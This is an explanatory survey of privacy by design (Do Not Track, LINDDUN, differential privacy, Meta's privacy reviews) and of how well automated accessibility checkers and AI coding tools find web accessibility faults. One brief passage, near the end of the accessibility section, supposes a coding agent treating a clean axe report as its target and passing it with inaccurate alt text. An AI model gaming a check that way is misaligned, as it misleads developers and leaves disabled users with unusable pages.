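The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted sites to stop collecting data about people's browsing, while advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted advertisements than to stop collecting the data. The dispute worsened in 2012, when Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that they need not honour a signal users had not chosen, because it did not reflect a preference. Privacy by default, the second of Cavoukian's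 principles, thus gave companies a reason to reject the signal altogether.

The main American advertising alliance left the Do Not Track talks in September 2013. A California law passed that year required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal. A few companies, including Twitter, honoured it for a time. W3C closed the group in 2019 because too few sites had adopted the standard. An agreed definition would have helped, but without a penalty for ignoring the signal, a company that honoured it would still have given up data that its competitors kept.

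### Weak demand and weak duties

Much the same incentives held back PETs. Rubinstein argues that companies earned large profits from advertising based on personal data and were reluctant to adopt anything that limited their supply of it. Customers put little pressure on them, partly because few people understood the risks or the tools. Firms that tried to build a business on substitute PETs failed, including Chaum's company, DigiCash, which went bankrupt in 1998. Governments' worries about money laundering further weakened support for anonymous payments.

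People may have cared about privacy even though demand for privacy tools was weak. In an interview with Schwartz (2012) for a privacy professionals' magazine, usability specialist Nathan Good described a small study of students at Berkeley. The researchers had expected iPhone users to switch location sharing on or off for all their apps. Many instead chose app by app, allowing it for maps and refusing it where it made no sense. People may ignore privacy tools that are hard to find and still use a simple switch in the right place.

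Regulators also told companies that building privacy in early would save money. Rubinstein found little evidence that privacy technology paid for itself. There was evidence that security faults are cheaper to fix at the design stage, but he left open whether the same holds for privacy.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect personal data, and its preamble said that these should apply when a system was being designed. Europe's data protection authorities later judged that this had not been enough to embed privacy in technology, and the GDPR later replaced the directive with a more explicit duty. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) says that many organisations had treated data protection as "window dressing", with long privacy policies and little effect on practice.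 It adds that the internet's designers had put functionality, scalability and openness ahead of privacy. In November 2013, after revelations of mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, their main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, began a concerted effort to build more privacy into internet protocols.

### Could better design have prevented the scandals?

Rubinstein and Good tried to test the doctrine against real events. As NYU Law's *Ira Rubinstein's paper wins award at Privacy Law Scholars Conference* (2012) describes, they derived design principles from fair information practices and asked whether following them would have prevented each of ten privacy incidents, five at Google and five at Facebook. They drew on engineering practices, such as collecting less data, and usability practices, such as explaining a choice when a user has to make it.

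The cases were well-known controversies. One was Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to its email service in 2010. Buzz automatically set each user to follow some of the people they emailed most, and could display the list publicly. The list might expose a journalist's source or a patient's therapist. Google had tested Buzz on its own staff but not with its usual outside testers, and within days of the launch it replaced automatic following with suggestions. Letting users start with an empty list and fill it themselves would have avoided the exposure.

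Google's Street View cars, which photographed roads for its maps, also recorded fragments of private traffic from unprotected wifi networks. The company wanted only the networks' names and locations, so software that discarded everything else would have been enough. Facebook's Beacon, launched in 2007, showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Facebook soon began asking for users' consent first, which it could have done from the start.

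In the version published in 2013, Rubinstein and Good concluded that the principles might have prevented all ten incidents. They show convincingly that better designs were technically available, and that in some cases the companies adopted them soon afterwards. The study is weaker evidence that privacy by design works in general. It covered only known failures, so it had no comparison group of products that followed the principles and caused a scandal anyway, or ignored them and caused none. Rubinstein and Good also knew what had gone wrong, and it is easier to pick the right principle in hindsight than to spot the danger in a product plan.

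Facebook's News Feed, another of the ten, launched in 2006. It gathered friends' activities into one stream, though users could already have found most of them by visiting each other's pages. A reviewer who checked only whether the feed respected existing permissions could have missed the danger and approved it. *Bridging the Gap Between Privacy and Design* (Mulligan and King, 2012) studied users' complaints and found that regulators' dominant theory, which treats privacy as individual control over information, offered little insight into why users felt violated.

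The study also cannot show that a company would have chosen the better design. Rubinstein told Schwartz that half of the incidents could be traced to a delay in releasing new privacy features, which suggested that the companies knew what to do or quickly worked it out. He was unsure why the delays occurred, but he saw a tension that usability experts could not resolve alone, because companies might fear that privacy features that worked too well would reduce the data they could collect and use.

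## Accessibility testing tools and what they can detect, 2008 to 2026

Programmers could turn the more mechanical parts of WCAG 2.0, such as the contrast formula, into automated checkers and run them on thousands of pages. Specialists have argued ever since about how much these checkers catch. Published figures range from 14% to 71%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies counted.

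### How a checker works

One widely used checker is Deque's *axe-core*, which the accessibility company gives away as open-source software. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. A browser loads the page, applies its styles and runs its scripts. The result is the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of all the elements on the page in their current state.
2. For each rule, the checker picks out the elements to which the rule applies, such as every image.
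3. It tests each of those elements. For an image, it looks for alt text or for a mark that the picture is only decoration.
4. It lists the elements that fail, with their place in the code and the rule they broke. If it can't decide, as with text over a photograph, it lists the element separately for a person to review.

The first step matters because a server may send an almost empty file that scripts then fill with products and menus. W3C noted in draft guidance (2014) that styles and scripts can change a document as it loads, so a tool that reads only the original file may not test the page that visitors see.

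Alt text shows where coded rules stop working. The FTC's *Complaint* (2025) against a software company called accessiBe describes a website where the alt text for a picture of a steak was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A checker would treat three versions of that image like this:

| Code for the steak photo | Checker's verdict | What a blind visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| No alt text | Fail | That there is an image, or perhaps its file name |
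| `alt="Brown bread on white ceramic plate"` | Pass | That the dish is bread |
| `alt=""` | Pass | Nothing, since empty alt text marks an image as decoration |

The rule checks whether an image has alternative text. It does not check whether the text is accurate, which depends on what the image shows, or whether the image is decorative, which depends on why the author included it.

Deque's policy is to report only faults it is sure of. In its early documentation for axe-core, Deque required a "zero false-positive rate", and in the current version it promises zero false positives, "bugs notwithstanding". It reasoned that professional developers would adopt automated tests only if they trusted them. According to Deque's *How we make decisions on rules*, a coding technique passes only if it works in a set list of browsers and screen readers, which includes only products with more than 1% of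 users. Because of this caution, axe-core does not report some real faults.

Trust and an open licence helped axe-core spread. Google includes a copy in Chrome's developer tools, and its page-auditing program, Lighthouse, uses axe-core to calculate an accessibility score. A version for code editors can flag faults as the developer types. Teams can also run axe-core in a build pipeline, the series of automatic checks that starts whenever someone submits new code, and refuse any change that fails. This gives developers an obvious test for the faults it can detect and a deadline for fixing them. *Automated testing won’t solve web accessibility*, an essay sceptical of checkers in general, argues that they work best in a pipeline, because they are better at keeping an accessible site accessible than at finding what is wrong with a bad one.

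### How much do checkers find?

*Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six checkers with human experts on nine pages from three Australian websites. Each tool found between 14% and 38% of the violations that the experts confirmed, and none covered more than half of the WCAG criteria. Some of the tools that found more were also less reliable, with only 66% to 71% of their reports correct. In *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves objected to research that uses outdated tools or tools that cannot test the DOM. If some of the six tools had these limitations, the study understates what a good checker could find at the time.

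*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes how the accessibility team at the UK Government Digital Service (GDS) deliberately built a page with 143 barriers in 19 categories and ran ten tools on it. The best tool found 37% of the barriers, counting errors and warnings. Another reached 41% if one also counts its prompts to check something by hand. Google's developer tools found 17%. Together, the ten tools found 71% and missed 42 barriers, including links marked only by their colour.

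Commenters on the post disagreed about which way the page was biased. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead W3C's work on common testing rules, said the page was so unrealistic that it would skew the results. He added that tools that raise fewer false alarms miss more real violations, which may partly explain why axe found only 29%. Steve Green thought the figures made the tools look too good because the page had no custom-built form controls, date pickers or carousels. Tools handle these poorly, and they caused most of the serious failures he encountered.

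Using several tools catches more issues than using one. Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, ran nine tools on 121 pages and found that each caught many issues the other eight missed.

Deque wrote *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* to replace the common claim that automation covers only 20% to 30% of accessibility. The company counted every issue that its software or its human auditors had recorded in first-time audits of more than 13,000 pages and page states. The software had found 169,242 of the 294,958 issues, or 57%. Its coverage was much lower when counted by criterion, since it found issues under only 16 of the 50 criteria.

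| Source | What it counted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Vigo and colleagues | Violations confirmed by experts on nine real pages | 14% to 38% for each tool |
| GDS test page | 143 planted barriers | 41% for the best tool, 71% for ten tools together |
| Deque, by issue | 294,958 issues from audits | 57% |
| Deque, by criterion | 50 WCAG criteria | 32% had at least one issue found by software |

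Much of the difference comes from whether individual issues or broken criteria are counted. Suppose a page has 60 phrases in pale grey text and a booking form that keyboard users can enter but not leave, so people who can't use a mouse can't make a booking. A checker that catches all the grey text and misses the form has found 98% of the issues but only half of the broken criteria.

Real pages resemble this example, because low contrast alone made up 30% of Deque's issues and software caught 83% of those. The GDS team planted many kinds of barrier on one page, so no single easily detected fault could dominate its total. The team also knew every barrier it had planted, whereas Deque's total left out any barrier its auditors missed, which raised the software's share.

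W3C has since dropped criterion 4.1.1, on well-formed code, from WCAG 2.2. It accounted for 34,488 of the issues in Deque's count, nearly all found by software. Without it, software found 138,105 of the remaining 260,470 issues, or 53%. A slide by the accessibility specialist Steve Faulkner, which Roselli later added to *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (2022), puts the share without it at 31%, but Deque's own table doesn't support so large a fall.

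A more serious weakness is that the software misses nearly all the issues under three criteria for keyboard use: whether everything works from the keyboard, whether the keyboard moves through the page in a sensible order, and whether users can see where they are. Auditors recorded 26,277 issues under these criteria, and the software found 234 of them, less than 1%. Deque's figure is a reasonable guide to how much repair work a team can find automatically, which is the purpose the company gives for it, but a poor guide to whether people can use the site.

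### Do experts agree with each other?

Vigo and colleagues and Deque both used human judgement as the standard, so its reliability matters. W3C expected at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators to agree on whether a page met a criterion that needs human testing. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper tested this with 25 experienced evaluators in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012). Working alone, each evaluator marked four pages, including a Facebook group and Bloomberg's home page, as pass, fail or not applicable on each of the 61 WCAG 2.0 criteria.

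Average agreement was about 73%, and only five of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on all four pages. Students with some training agreed with each other just as often but were less accurate. The experienced evaluators had an error rate of about 29%. Pooling the findings of two of them worked best, catching at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false positives.

These error rates measure how often evaluators departed from the majority view of the experienced evaluators, which the researchers took as the correct answer. That majority may have been wrong about what would stop a disabled visitor. Harper wrote on his blog, *Bugs Become Features*, that missing the 80% target was not a deal-breaker, since evaluators did agree at around 70%. He thought discussion among them might raise the figure, but knew of no study that had tried it.

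He is right that 73% is close to the 80% target, which was itself a round number. But a page that fails one criterion does not conform, so a single disputed judgement can reverse the verdict. Two careful, competent auditors may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same page. Human graders of AI safety tests face the same problem wherever the marking rule leaves room for judgement.

### Problems outside the guidelines

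Even if everyone agreed on how to apply WCAG, it might not cover the problems that users have. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 32 blind people carried out everyday tasks, such as booking concert tickets or looking up council tax, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site, and the participants ran into 1,383 problems in total. WCAG 2.0 had a directly relevant criterion for 50.4% of them.

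The largest group of problems that the guidelines did not cover, 187 of them, involved information that was missing from the page where users expected it or was on a page where they did not expect it. For example, users looking for driving tips on a motoring site eventually found them under "Learn to Drive". Even when the guidelines covered a problem, following them did not always prevent it. In 41 of the 117 cases where users could not tell where a link led, the site had followed the guidelines on describing links.

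The paper's most alarming claim is that sites conforming to WCAG 2.0 did not cause significantly fewer problems. This is also its weakest claim, because the researchers could find only four conforming sites and had to group three near misses with them. In the paper's table, those seven sites averaged 59 problems each, and the other nine averaged 108. Sites that violated more criteria also tended to cause more problems per user, once the researchers excluded one extreme case. With so few sites, the lack of a statistically significant difference is not good evidence that conformance makes no difference.

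On an accessibility mailing list, Andrew Kirkpatrick accepted that the uncovered problems were real but doubted that an accessibility standard should cover them. Watson (2012) largely agreed. She wrote that a slow page is slow for everybody, and that where information belongs is subjective, so designers should decide it by testing with users. She also pointed out that the paper itself was an untagged PDF, so it lacked the structure that screen readers rely on.

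Power and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They cited earlier research in which blind people rated problems they shared with sighted users as more severe, and they noted that WCAG already includes some usability matters, such as helping users identify errors. This seems a good reason to test with disabled users, though not necessarily to write a criterion for every problem they find. Even if one accepts the objection and removes all six disputed categories (256 problems), WCAG covers only about 62% of the remaining problems.

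A checker finds only some of the violations that experts find, and experts working from WCAG look for only some of the problems that users have. A website can therefore pass a checker's tests and still be hard to use.

### Overlays and the accessiBe case

A company that wants to comply without rebuilding its website might buy an overlay, a script that changes how a page looks and behaves in the visitor's browser without changing the site's own code. accessiBe, the company in the steak example, sold an overlay called accessWidget for $490 a year for sites with under 1,000 pages. The company advertised that one line of code would immediately meet 30% of WCAG's requirements, that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours, and that the software would then rescan the site daily to deal with new content.

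According to the FTC, manual tests found accessibility violations on sites running accessWidget in many industries. A keyboard user could get stuck in a reservation form. A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button, and in a mortgage calculator it read a 20% down payment as "text". In each case the overlay had to infer the author's meaning from code that did not express it. The overlay also did nothing for PDF files, or for checkout pages on another company's site unless that company had installed it too. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they examined. The FTC also accused the company of paying for favourable reviews that looked independent.

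The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made it final that April. The order required the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant. Because accessiBe settled, no court tested the allegations. The complaint gives examples of failures but doesn't estimate how common they were.

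The FTC's order lets accessiBe keep selling overlays and does not require its customers to repair their sites. It also shows that precise criteria are useful for more than building checkers. Because accessiBe had promised WCAG compliance, the FTC could test that promise by examining websites for violations.

### Code written by AI

AI coding assistants could improve accessibility without developers having to install a special tool. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) began *CodeA11y* by testing whether an ordinary assistant, GitHub Copilot, already did so. They gave 16 developers, nearly all of them students, four tasks on copies of real websites, such as adding a sign-up form. Doing each task properly required accessible code, but the instructions never mentioned accessibility.

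No participant asked Copilot for accessible code, including the two who knew about WCAG. Copilot made no statistically significant difference to the results. It sometimes produced good form labels by copying patterns from elsewhere on the site. It also suggested empty alt text with a note to fill it in, which some participants pasted unchanged. An automated checker treated those images as decorative and did not flag them.

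The researchers built an extension called CodeA11y to address these failures. One part writes accessible code by default, a second uses axe's error reports to suggest repairs, and a third reminds the developer to finish the work that has to be done by hand. Another 20 developers tried both Copilot and the extension, again without knowing the purpose of the study. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average form-label score rose from 0.5 with Copilot to 1.5 with CodeA11y. Button contrast rose from 0.7 to 1.3 and alt text from 0.1 to 0.7, though these two gains only just reached statistical significance.

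When interviewers asked about new coding practices, only four participants mentioned accessibility. The improvement came mostly from a changed default, and the developers had learned little. However, the default could not supply information that only a person had. Nobody using CodeA11y left alt text empty, but half still wrote uninformative descriptions, and many closed the reminders.

More recent research has tested whether AI models can repair pages with known faults. In tests for *WebAccessVL* (2026), GPT-5 cut the average number of violations per page from 5.3 to 1.7, but it rebuilt the sites from scratch, which few owners would accept. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task cut violations to about a tenth and kept closer to the original design. The repair agent in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) was less successful. It removed some violations but left many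 in place and added new ones, including empty labels. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, points out that the field has few shared benchmarks, which makes such results hard to compare.

The GAAD Foundation (2025), which promotes accessibility, launched a public benchmark called the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) with the software company ServiceNow. It has models build web pages from scratch in 28 categories and ranks the models by the accessibility faults in those pages. GPT-5.2 Pro leads the published ranking but is several releases behind OpenAI's newest models, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

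AIMAC reports an average of 13.4 violations per AI-written science page across 42 models. A yearly scan of a million home pages found an average of 45.0 errors on real science sites. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AIMAC used axe-core and the yearly scan used a different checker. Demonstration pages also lack the advertising, old code and third-party parts that working sites collect. Low contrast was still among the most common faults, even though it is one of the easiest for software to detect.

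A benchmark scored by axe-core does not measure whether alt text is accurate. For *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson asked models for menus and form fields without mentioning accessibility and collected ten versions of each. He tried using an AI model as the judge, but reviewed the code by hand. *AccessGuru* (2025), which presents a system that combines checkers with language models, uses software to score faults in code and layout, but compares corrections that depend on meaning with those of human experts.

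Deque is now connecting its checker directly to coding agents. Deque's *The State of Accessibility 2025* (2025) shows an agent looking up the requirements, writing the code and running the axe tests on it under a developer's supervision. This could remove many simple faults before anyone sees the page. But it also makes a clean axe report the agent's target, and the agent can reach that target with inaccurate image descriptions, such as one that describes a picture of steak as bread.

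## Privacy methods, reviews and technical guarantees, 2010 to 2026

Because outsiders can rarely see how a company handles data, privacy engineers put much of their effort into methods for examining a design before anyone builds it. In threat modelling, one such method, a team draws a diagram of the system and systematically works out what could go wrong. Security engineers already had Microsoft's version, STRIDE. In 2011 researchers at KU Leuven, where Gürses and her colleagues had called privacy by design too vague, published a privacy version, LINDDUN.

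### A running app under LINDDUN

The name is an acronym of seven types of privacy threat. Take a fitness app that records a runner's route by GPS and shares it with friends. The team starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and companies involved, the programs that handle the data, the places that store them, and the flows between all of these. The app's main flows might be:

- from the phone to the company's server: exact location every few seconds, and heart rate
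- from the server to a database: each run, with the runner's account and the date
- from the database to friends' phones: the route as a line on a map
- from the database to a public map: everyone's runs combined, to show popular paths
- from the server to an advertising company: location and a device number

The team also marks trust boundaries, the points where data pass to a less trusted party. The flow to the advertising company crosses one, so it needs particular attention.

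The analysts then go through the seven threat types for each part of the diagram. LINDDUN provides a "threat tree" for each type, which, as *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) explains, branches from the general threat into more specific causes. The running app has at least one plausible threat of every type:

| Threat type | Example in the running app | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | A stranger combines a runner's routes and learns her weekly routine | Show strangers only distance and time |
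| Identifying | Routes that start at one house reveal who an anonymous runner is | Cut off both ends of each route |
| Non-repudiation | A dated route proves that she was near a clinic | Don't store exact times, and let her delete runs |
| Detecting | The message "this run is private" reveals that she went out | Give the same reply for hidden and non-existent runs |
| Data disclosure | The advertising company gets exact routes when it needs only a city | Send only the city |
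| Unawareness and unintervenability | She doesn't know that strangers can see her routes, or can't stop it | Ask her before sharing the first run |
| Non-compliance | The company keeps runs that it promised to delete | Schedule deletion and check that it happens |

Finally, the team ranks the threats and chooses countermeasures, which can create new threats. If the app hides everything within 200 metres of the runner's home, each public route starts on the edge of a circle centred on the house, and three different starting points are enough to calculate where the house is. A better design uses a circle that contains the house but is centred elsewhere, and keeps the same circle for every run.

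In January 2018 an Australian student noticed that the public map of Strava, a fitness app, showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. The outlines were visible because soldiers had been exercising there and few other people nearby used the app. The map named nobody, so a team that checked only for threats to individual runners could easily have approved it.

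### Missed threats and hours of work

Wuyts (2015), in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*, tested LINDDUN on 54 computer science students. Working in pairs, they analysed a planned system for reading household electricity, gas and water meters remotely. The average pair found about 12 genuine threats and reported another five that were irrelevant or did not follow the method. On average, the pairs found only 56% of the threats that the method should have revealed, though 73% of the students believed they had found all the important ones.

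The work took an average of 33 hours per pair, or nearly three hours for each genuine threat. The students were new to the method, and experienced analysts would probably be faster. In an earlier study of STRIDE, participants caught an even smaller share of the threats, 36%. That study used a different system, so the two figures don't show which method is better, but they suggest that threat modelling is hard in general.

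Wuyts also tested whether LINDDUN had gaps. She and another LINDDUN specialist had found 22 threats in the meter system. Three privacy researchers who did not know LINDDUN then spent about a week on the same system and found 13 more. LINDDUN had therefore revealed 22 of 35 known threats, or 63%. It had missed inference (working out new facts from data that look harmless) and the collection or sharing of more data than necessary. The current "data disclosure" type addresses the second gap by covering excessive collection. The senior researcher also raised harms to society, which LINDDUN largely omits because it focuses on individuals. The three researchers' findings are an uncertain benchmark, however, because only three threats appeared in all of their reports.

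A lighter version, LINDDUN GO, replaces the trees with 35 cards that a group discusses in turn, usually for several hours. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues describe how three newcomers tried it on a shared charging station for electric cars. They found the flaw built into the design, which sent detailed household meter readings to an outside forecasting company, and some threats they had not foreseen. They could not assess the "detecting" cards because nobody had yet decided the details these required, such as the wording of error messages. The unforeseen threats are better evidence that the cards help than the flaw is, since the team had put the flaw there itself.

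AI models can now help list threats. *PriMod4AI* (2026) used language models to list threats for each flow in a diagram, and the results often covered a broad range of threat types for a single flow. This makes long lists easy to produce, but the number of types doesn't show how many of the threats are real.

Few companies seem to work this way. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022) reports interviews with 30 software practitioners in nine countries. Most did not know of any privacy engineering standards, and their companies handled privacy project by project, without a system. *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice* (Pallas, Koerner and colleagues, including Wuyts, 2024) likewise describes uptake in industry as "still relatively low".

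### Design strategies and standards

In 2012, the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman first set out eight privacy design strategies, a much shorter list than a threat catalogue. Each strategy is a verb that a team can apply to a product.

Four of them concern the data. A team could *minimise* data by dropping the heart rate if the app doesn't need it, and *separate* data by keeping routes on each runner's phone instead of in one central database. It could *abstract* data by publishing "5 km in north Leeds" instead of a line on a map, and *hide* data by encrypting the stored routes. The other four concern how the company behaves. It should *inform* runners about who sees their data, give them *control* over those data, *enforce* its privacy policy internally and *demonstrate* to outsiders that it has done so.

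The practitioners whom Iwaya and colleagues interviewed used encryption widely and the other strategies less often. This fits Rubinstein's account of which tools businesses preferred, because encryption lets a company keep everything it has collected.

NIST tried to give privacy engineers an equivalent of security's three classic objectives, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Lefkovitz, Nadeau and colleagues (2017), in *Building the Bridge Between Privacy and Cybersecurity for Federal Systems*, explain NIST's three privacy engineering objectives:

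- Predictability: people can make reliable assumptions about what a system does with personal data.
- Manageability: the operator can change, delete or selectively disclose particular pieces of data.
- Disassociability: the system handles data without connecting them to a person or device any more than it needs to for its operation.

NIST also has analysts look for "problematic data actions" rather than threats. A problematic data action is anything a system does with personal data that could cause people a problem, whether or not someone authorised it. For example, some communities objected to smart electricity meters mainly because the readings can reveal what people do at home, and worried less that the utility would lose the data. A security analyst is unlikely to call such a meter a threat, because it is authorised to send the readings.

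NIST's Privacy Framework is a voluntary catalogue of privacy outcomes for whole organisations, grouped under five headings: identify, govern, control, communicate and protect. An organisation lists the outcomes it achieves now and those it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. The current version is still 1.0, from January 2020. NIST published a draft of version 1.1 in April 2025, with a new section on AI, and NIST (2026) promised the final text during 2026. It had not appeared by 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026).

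Privacy by design became a formal international standard in January 2023, more than twelve years after the Jerusalem resolution. *Consumer protection — Privacy by design for consumer goods and services* (ISO 31700-1, 2023) sets out 27 requirements under separate headings. They include assigning roles, assessing privacy risks, designing tests for privacy controls and planning what happens to personal data at the end of a product's life. The standard doesn't prescribe a design method or a technology. *Standards at a glance*, from the British standards body BSI, notes that ISO wrote it so that third parties can assess whether a company conforms.

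Such an assessor would mostly check a process. A company can show that it drew a data flow diagram, completed a Privacy Framework profile and carried out the risk assessment in ISO 31700-1, and still release an app that shows strangers where runners live. Hoepman's strategies and NIST's objectives concern the product, but a tester can apply them only after a team turns them into a specific requirement, such as "the server never receives the first 200 metres of a route". The tester can then check that requirement by recording what the phone sends.

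### A mathematical definition of privacy

Differential privacy is the clearest case of a privacy goal with an exact definition. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics about groups of people. A procedure that adds random noise to its results is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely whichever way one person's data are changed. In symbols, a procedure M satisfies the definition if

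Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn from a result about one person's data. At ε = 0 the result doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private and useless. A larger ε allows more accuracy and gives less protection.

The simplest example is older than the definition. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 runners whether they have ever gone running while off sick from work. In a common version of the method, each runner does the following in private:

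1. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

A runner who has done it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3 for both "yes" and "no" answers, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The researcher can still estimate the true rate, p. A quarter of all runners say "yes" because of the coins alone, and half of the guilty ones say it because they answer truthfully:

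share of "yes" answers = 1/4 + p/2

If 40% say "yes", then p = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30, so about 30% of the runners have done it. A single answer reveals much less. If someone who knows the 30% rate hears one runner say "yes", their estimate of the probability that she did it should rise from 30% to about 56%, so she can still plausibly deny it.

This protection makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 runners, the coins alone typically shift the estimate of 300 guilty runners by about 27 people either way. If the runners trusted the researcher with their true answers, she could add noise only to the published total, and the typical error would be only 1.3 people for the same ε. Protection also weakens as each runner answers more questions, because the epsilons add up. Ten such questions give a total of about 11 and allow a ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

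Differential privacy protects individuals but does not hide facts about groups. Noise added to Strava's map could have concealed whether a particular soldier ran around a base, but the combined runs of hundreds of soldiers would still have shown the base's outline.

### The dispute over epsilon

Google added a more elaborate form of randomised response to its Chrome browser in 2014. It used the method to learn, for example, which home pages users had set, since malicious software often changes them. Apple followed in 2016, collecting statistics such as which emoji were popular and which new words people were typing. Both companies added noise to the data on the user's device, so users did not have to trust them with the true answers.

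Users still had to trust the choice of epsilon. Apple did not at first publish its values, so Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked them out from its Mac software in 2017. They found an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item sent, but the total could reach 16 per day, and the allowance was renewed every day. With an epsilon of 16, one person's data can be nearly nine million times as likely as another's to produce the same output. Apple objected that the researchers had added together different kinds of data that it did not link to each other. The definition of differential privacy doesn't settle this disagreement, which depends on what Apple would do with the data it received.

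The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables and matched them with commercial data, confirming the identities of about 52 million people. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the danger was smaller than the Bureau claimed, because guesswork would have reconstructed many of the records equally well. Other critics worried that the noise that differential privacy adds would make the data less accurate. The Bureau published state population totals without noise, but noise can distort the figures for a small town or a minority group within it. Alabama sued to stop the plan but failed to obtain an injunction.

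In the spring of 2021 the Bureau released test data with an epsilon of 12.2. After users of census data complained, it raised epsilon to 19.61 for the final tables used to draw electoral districts. That permits a ratio of more than 300 million, which sounds like no protection at all. Defenders point out that this is a worst-case limit, spread over a very large number of statistics, and that a realistic attacker would learn far less. That is a reasonable defence of the Bureau's tables, but it relies on judgements about likely attackers, which the mathematical guarantee was meant to make unnecessary.

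W3C based its contrast threshold on measurements of eyesight, but nobody has derived epsilon in a comparable way, because the right value depends on how much accuracy is worth and how much harm a disclosure would do. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan reported that practitioners had no agreed way to choose epsilon and proposed a public register of the values in use. NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in 2025 and then proposed a similar public database of deployments, which it planned to finalise in 2026. A register would make an unusually weak choice of epsilon easier to spot, though it would not tell a company which value to choose.

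### Privacy review and control of data flows

Large companies rely on privacy review before launch because most product decisions don't involve published statistics. A product team describes what data a new feature will use, why, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it. Reviewers look for risks and set conditions, such as a shorter storage period. The review is a release gate if the team cannot launch until someone confirms that the conditions have been met. A 2019 FTC order required Facebook, now Meta, to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product.

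A review of an app's plan can miss what its code does. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid, 2022) explains that app developers often add ready-made advertising code, which may collect users' location without the developers' knowledge. The settings that limit this collection can be five levels down in a menu. In a survey experiment with 400 people who had developed mobile apps, those who read about the privacy consequences for users were significantly less likely to choose personalised advertisements. Participants' income did not depend on their answers, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

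Large companies have a related problem controlling how they use data they already hold. In a 2021 document, which the news site Motherboard published in 2022, Facebook engineers warned that they lacked the control over their systems needed to promise that the company would never use certain data for a certain purpose. The company therefore could not reliably follow the 1973 principle on reusing information, even if it wanted to.

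In 2024, Meta described Policy Zones, a system that restricts data to its permitted purposes. If a user provides a phone number only to secure her account, engineers label the number with that purpose, and the label stays attached as programs copy and process it. When a program tries to send the number to another destination, the system compares the label with the destination's purpose. At first it only records violations, so that engineers can repair legitimate programs before it starts blocking. The FTC had accused Facebook of using such security numbers for advertising, which this system could prevent automatically. But it depends on correct labels, and it doesn't address whether Meta should have collected the data.

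Pallas and colleagues argue that companies should often accept such controls even though a determined engineer may find a way round them. Methods with formal guarantees can be slow and difficult to fit into existing systems, and the GDPR requires companies to reduce risk, but not to prove they have removed it. They think an imperfect control on the use of data may be better than a perfect one that nobody installs. This argument is persuasive for honest mistakes by employees, but weaker when the company itself profits from the forbidden use.

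### Meta automates its risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including privacy reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the conditions for launch. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the conditions. Previously, a feature could not reach users until human reviewers had approved it.

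Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Its case has some merit, because many changes resemble earlier ones and software can apply a settled rule faster and more consistently than a tired reviewer. Experts would also have more time for difficult cases. The New York Times and other outlets reported that in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that better technical controls had reduced the need for manual work.

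Critics included current and former employees. One former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would mean higher risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. According to NPR, the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, such as AI safety and risks to young people, which is hard to reconcile with limiting automation to low-risk decisions.

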